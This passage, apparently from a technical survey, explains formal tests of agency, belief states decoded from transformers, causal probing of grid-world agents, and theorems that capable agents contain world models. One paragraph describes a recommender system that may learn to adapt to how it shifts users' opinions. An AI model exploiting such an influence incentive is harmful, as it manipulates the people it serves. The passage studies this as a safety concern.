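| Both | 0.30 | 0.70 | Right |

A mouse that learns of these changes and adapts to them is an agent. The changes have to last long enough for the mouse to learn of them, for instance over many runs on the same ice.

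An ordinary causal Bayesian network can't represent this adaptation, because changing one of its tables leaves the others unchanged. Kenton and colleagues therefore give each variable a second node for its mechanism. An arrow from one mechanism node to another means that changing the first mechanism changes the second. In the mouse example, arrows run from the mechanisms for slipping and for finding cheese to the mouse's decision rule. An experimenter can find such arrows by varying one node, holding all the others fixed except one, and checking whether that one changes.

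Further interventions distinguish goals from means. If the experimenter makes the chance of finding cheese independent of the mouse's position, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means of finding cheese. Finding cheese affects nothing else in the model, so it counts as the goal. The experimenter also checks that the mouse stops adapting when its choice no longer affects anything.

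A rock that happens to block a pipe fails the test, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A thermostat also fails, because if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count the process of reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, which no longer changes. Under Abel and colleagues' suggestion, the thermostat would count as an agent on its own, because it both affects the temperature and responds to it.

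The test can also reveal an incentive that an ordinary graph omits. An earlier proposal was to reward recommendation systems for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, so that they would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that such models usually learn from past users' behaviour. If recommendations changed people's opinions differently, the model would change, and so would the system's policy. The system may therefore be adapting to how it influences people, even though the ordinary graph shows no path from the user's later opinions to the system's reward.

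Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies the right decisions and goals under five assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to the changes. When an assumption fails, the result can be wrong. For example, the procedure treats a person and a robot that share a goal as a single agent. The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes in the model. If the experimenter leaves out the cheese, the mouse's position looks like its goal.

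### What a memory state means

In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) ask whether one can consistently treat a system's memory states as beliefs and its actions as the pursuit of a goal. Their answer depends only on how the system works now, not on how it came about, so a finished policy can qualify even if Kenton and colleagues would reject it.

An interpretation includes a set of hidden states h and a model κ(h′, s′ | h, a), which gives the probability of the next hidden state and reading after an action. It also includes a map ψ that assigns each memory state m a probability distribution ψ(h | m) over hidden states. The hidden states are part of the interpretation and need not match any real world state w.

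Suppose the system is in memory state m, takes action a, reads s′ and moves to memory state m′. The map is consistent if the new memory state always stands for the correctly updated belief:

ψ(h′ | m′) = ∑ κ(h′, s′ | h, a) ψ(h | m) / ∑ κ(h″, s′ | h, a) ψ(h | m)

The upper sum runs over h and the lower one over h and h″. This is the usual belief update, except that the memory update comes first and the beliefs must be consistent with it. A reading that has zero probability under the model does not constrain the map.

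The tiger agent's count meets the condition. When a growl from the left takes the count from 1 to 2, the probability of a tiger on the left rises from 0.85 to 0.970, as the condition requires. The five-node agent that remembers only its latest hearing does not meet the condition with the same model. Its state "last growl on the left" should stand for 0.85 if it hears a growl on the left just after opening a door, but for 0.5 if it hears one on the right and then one on the left.

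For a system to have a goal as well, each action must be optimal, under some reward function, for the belief that ψ assigns to the current memory state. The rewards are also part of the interpretation, and the system never observes them. Biehl and Virgo show that such systems exist by constructing one for Sondik's problem with two hidden states. Its memory is a single number between 0 and 1, and it changes its action when that number crosses 0.1188.

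One system may admit many consistent maps. Suppose the model says that hearings are correct with probability c, and let a count of d stand for the belief

ψ(left | d) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − c)/c)ᵈ).

Each growl then changes the odds by the right factor for every c between 0 and 1, so the count could express the beliefs of an agent with excellent or poor hearing. The actions don't determine how good the hearing is either. Opening a door at a count of 2 or −2 is the best long-run rule if hearing is 85% reliable and the penalty for meeting the tiger is 100, but also if hearing is 65% reliable and the penalty is 20. An interpretation with a single hidden state is consistent for any system. If every action also earned the same reward, every action would be optimal, and any system, even a rock, would count as solving a POMDP.

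Biehl and Virgo distinguish consistent beliefs from correct ones. Their consistency condition concerns only the system, so an agent may reason consistently from a false model. Comparing the model with the real environment can rule out some interpretations. For example, two successive growls agree 74.5% of the time if hearing is 85% reliable, and 54.5% of the time if it is 65% reliable. But if we require the model to be correct, we can no longer describe an agent as mistaken about its world.

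The definition also requires exact updating, which excludes systems that only approximate Bayes' rule, and it assumes that the researcher knows the system's internal dynamics. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) drops that assumption and interprets only a system's outward behaviour. The intentional stance is Dennett's idea of treating a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Interpreting behaviour alone suits systems that nobody can look inside, but it cannot determine what a particular memory state means.

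### Belief states decoded from a network

A researcher who trains a neural network can choose the process that generates its training data and read every internal value. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences from processes with known hidden states. The residual stream is a list of numbers that a transformer keeps for each position in the sequence, and each layer adds its results to it. They tested whether these numbers contained the belief of an ideal observer who knew the process and had seen the same symbols. The networks took no actions, so they were passive observers in the perception-action loop.

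The first process, Mess3, has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. A belief about three states is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. The beliefs that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal, with fine structure at every scale. Shai and colleagues used linear regression to predict the belief's three probabilities from the 64 numbers in the final layer. The decoded points reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

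A flexible enough method might find such a figure in any data, so they ran several checks. The fit was about as good when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, so it did not come from the architecture alone.

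A network trained only to predict the next symbol may need to keep information that affects only later symbols. One example is a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit, watched by an observer who joins at an unknown point. After seeing "01", the observer knows that the random digit comes next. After "10", the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The next digit therefore has an even chance of being a 1 in both cases, but the digit after it has a probability of being a 1 of 0 after "01" and 0.75 after "10". A network that didn't distinguish the two cases would make worse predictions one step later.

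Shai and colleagues tested this with a process that emits two random digits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. An ideal observer has 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next digit. The distances between the network's representations of these beliefs closely matched the distances between the beliefs themselves (R² = 0.95), but matched the distances between next-digit predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). No single layer contained the full belief, and regression could recover it only from all the layers together.

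A network can predict well even if linear regression cannot find its beliefs. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that predicts the third process perfectly but does not represent the beliefs linearly. The result that training produces a linear representation is therefore an empirical finding, and it comes from processes with three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. For natural language, a complete belief would need more numbers than the residual stream has, so a network could represent it only in compressed form.

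### Whether the network uses what it stores

Decoding a belief shows that the network's state carries information about the hidden state, but not that the output depends on that information. A thermostat's counter, for example, records how often the heating has come on but does not affect the heating. Shai and colleagues say that they did not directly test whether their networks use the beliefs for Bayesian updating. In 2025, Piotrowski, Riechers, Filan and Shai examined how small transformers compute their representations. They described attention, which combines information from different positions, as carrying out a constrained form of belief updating.

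The more direct test is to change the stored belief and observe the output. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) describes a well-known example from 2022. Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, then decoded the state of the board from its internal values. When they altered these values to represent a different board, the predicted moves changed to fit the new board, even for boards unlike any in the training data. This shows that the network's predictions depend on the representation.

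Interventions can also be used to test memory without access to the network's internal values. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021), Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues placed trained agents in small grid worlds and modelled them with the same four-variable loop as Ay and Zahedi. In one experiment, a patch of grass or sand at the start of a wide corridor indicated whether a reward lay to the left or right at the far end. The agent could see only one tile in each direction, so it had to retain the cue on the way. One agent had an internal memory and the other had none, but both almost always found the reward. Delétang and colleagues then pushed each agent to the opposite wall partway along the corridor.

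| Situation | Correct end reached, agent with memory | Correct end reached, agent without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Grass, no push | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| Sand, no push | 0.996 | 0.977 |
| Grass, pushed to the right | 0.996 | 0.107 |
| Sand, pushed to the left | 0.996 | 0.004 |

The agent without memory had stored the cue in its position. It moved to one wall after seeing the cue and then followed that wall, much as Peshkin's cart used an external bit. Watching undisturbed runs could not have revealed this, because both agents took the direct route to the correct side. The push shows that the agent with memory did not rely on its position, but it does not show what form the cue took in its memory.

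A second experiment tested what an agent responds to. During training, one agent always found the reward on the left when the floor was sand and on the right when it was grass. In that setting it went left in 99.6% of the runs with the reward on the left. When the experimenters placed the reward independently of the floor, the figure fell to 53.6%, because the agent was mainly following the floor. An agent trained on all four combinations of floor and reward still went to the reward 99.6% of the time. Someone who saw only the success rates from the first setting might have concluded that both agents were seeking the reward.

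When a network also acts, a probe may decode a belief that is systematically wrong. For example, if the network falls into self-delusion, the decoded belief will change as if the network's own guesses were evidence. To check for this, a researcher would have to compare the decoded belief with the correct updates for observed and for chosen actions.

### Must a capable agent have a world model?

Some researchers have tried to prove that any sufficiently capable agent contains a model of its world, whatever its internal design. An early example is the good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970). Richens and Everitt point out that it proves only that some optimal controller is a deterministic function of the system's state, which is weaker than the common summary that every good controller must be a model of the system it controls. The function could be trivial, for example if the controller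 always takes the same action.

Richens and Everitt's theorem concerns an agent that makes a single decision. The environment is a causal Bayesian network, and the agent may observe only part of it. The agent must do well after many different changes to the environment, and it is told about each change before it acts. They prove that for almost all such problems, anyone who knows how an optimal agent would act after each change can reconstruct the network, including hidden variables, as far as it affects the agent's payoff. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the reconstruction's errors grow in proportion to the agent's shortfall.

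An agent's choices can reveal a probability. Suppose the agent must open one of the tiger's doors without listening, and the tiger is naturally on the left with unknown probability p. An experimenter announces that someone has put the tiger on the left with probability r and otherwise left it where it was. The tiger is then on the left with probability r + (1 − r)p, and an optimal agent opens the right-hand door when this exceeds 0.5. If the agent switches from the left door to the right at r = 0.2, then 0.2 + 0.8p = 0.5, so p = 0.375.

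The theorem allows for partial observation, but it assumes that the agent's decision can affect its payoff directly and not the parts of the environment on which the payoff depends. This excludes most problems in the perception-action loop, where acting changes what happens next. Richens and Everitt expect that the result can be extended, because they made this assumption mainly to simplify the proofs. They also concede that the theorem requires an agent to be robust to a large set of changes, and that an agent that copes with fewer of them may reveal only part of the network.

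Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a theorem in which actions do affect the world, but the agent observes the state completely. The environment must have finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and transition probabilities that stay the same over time. The agent is deterministic and accepts goals that consist of a sequence of steps, or a choice between such sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible one, for every goal up to depth n. Its policy then determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P = P(w′ | w, a), with an error of at most

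√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

The estimate comes from the agent's choices between two goals. Suppose the robot in the corridor can try to go east from the first cell 50 times. For each k, it commits to succeeding either at most k times or more than k times, and its first move shows which it chose. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9, a perfect agent chooses "more than k" up to k = 44 and "at most k" from k = 45. Dividing 45 by 50 gives the correct probability of 0.9. The table shows the largest possible error for this transition.

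| Goal depth n | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| 101 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 1,001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on very long goals must reveal a fairly accurate model. The model's error may still be large relative to the probability of a rare transition, so the agent need not know about unlikely events in detail. An agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not have a model at all. Its choices show which action is most likely to succeed, but they put no useful limits on the probabilities. In experiments, Richens and colleagues also recovered accurate models from agents that fell well short of the competence the theorem assumes.

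The theorem counts against Brooks's 1991 argument that an agent can use the world itself as its best model and do without an internal one. But the theorem shows only that the agent's policy contains the information in a model. The researcher extracts the model, and may have to test the agent on many unusual goals to do so. The agent need not store the transition probabilities in any one place or use them to plan. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to intervene on its internal state, as in the Othello experiment.

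In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extends the result to agents that act at random and to partially observable environments. For random agents in a fully observed world, δ must be below 0.5, because otherwise an agent could answer every either-or question by tossing a coin. One of the two options in the robot's bet always comes true if the robot makes all its attempts, so an agent that tossed a coin would win half the time and reveal nothing about the world. Below that limit, a random agent must favour the more likely option whenever the difference is large enough, but the guarantee is weaker than for a deterministic agent. For the robot's 50 attempts and δ = 0.1, the largest possible error is about 0.085, compared with 0.045 from the deterministic formula for goals of the same depth.

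Cifuentes also requires the agent to succeed at fewer goals. The original theorem assumes competence at all goals of a given depth, whose number grows doubly exponentially with the depth. In his version, each goal offers a choice between only two sequences, so the number grows singly exponentially. The error shrinks faster, roughly in proportion to (log n)/n instead of 1/√n.

Partial observability limits what any theorem of this kind can recover. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many sets of hidden states can generate the same sequences of symbols. In the tiger problem, the wrong growls could come from the agent's poor hearing or from an echo in the hall. Suppose both explanations give every reading the same probability after every sequence of actions. If the agent's goals concern only its readings and actions, any policy works equally well under either explanation. The agent's choices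 could then reveal how its readings depend on its actions, but not which hidden states produce them.
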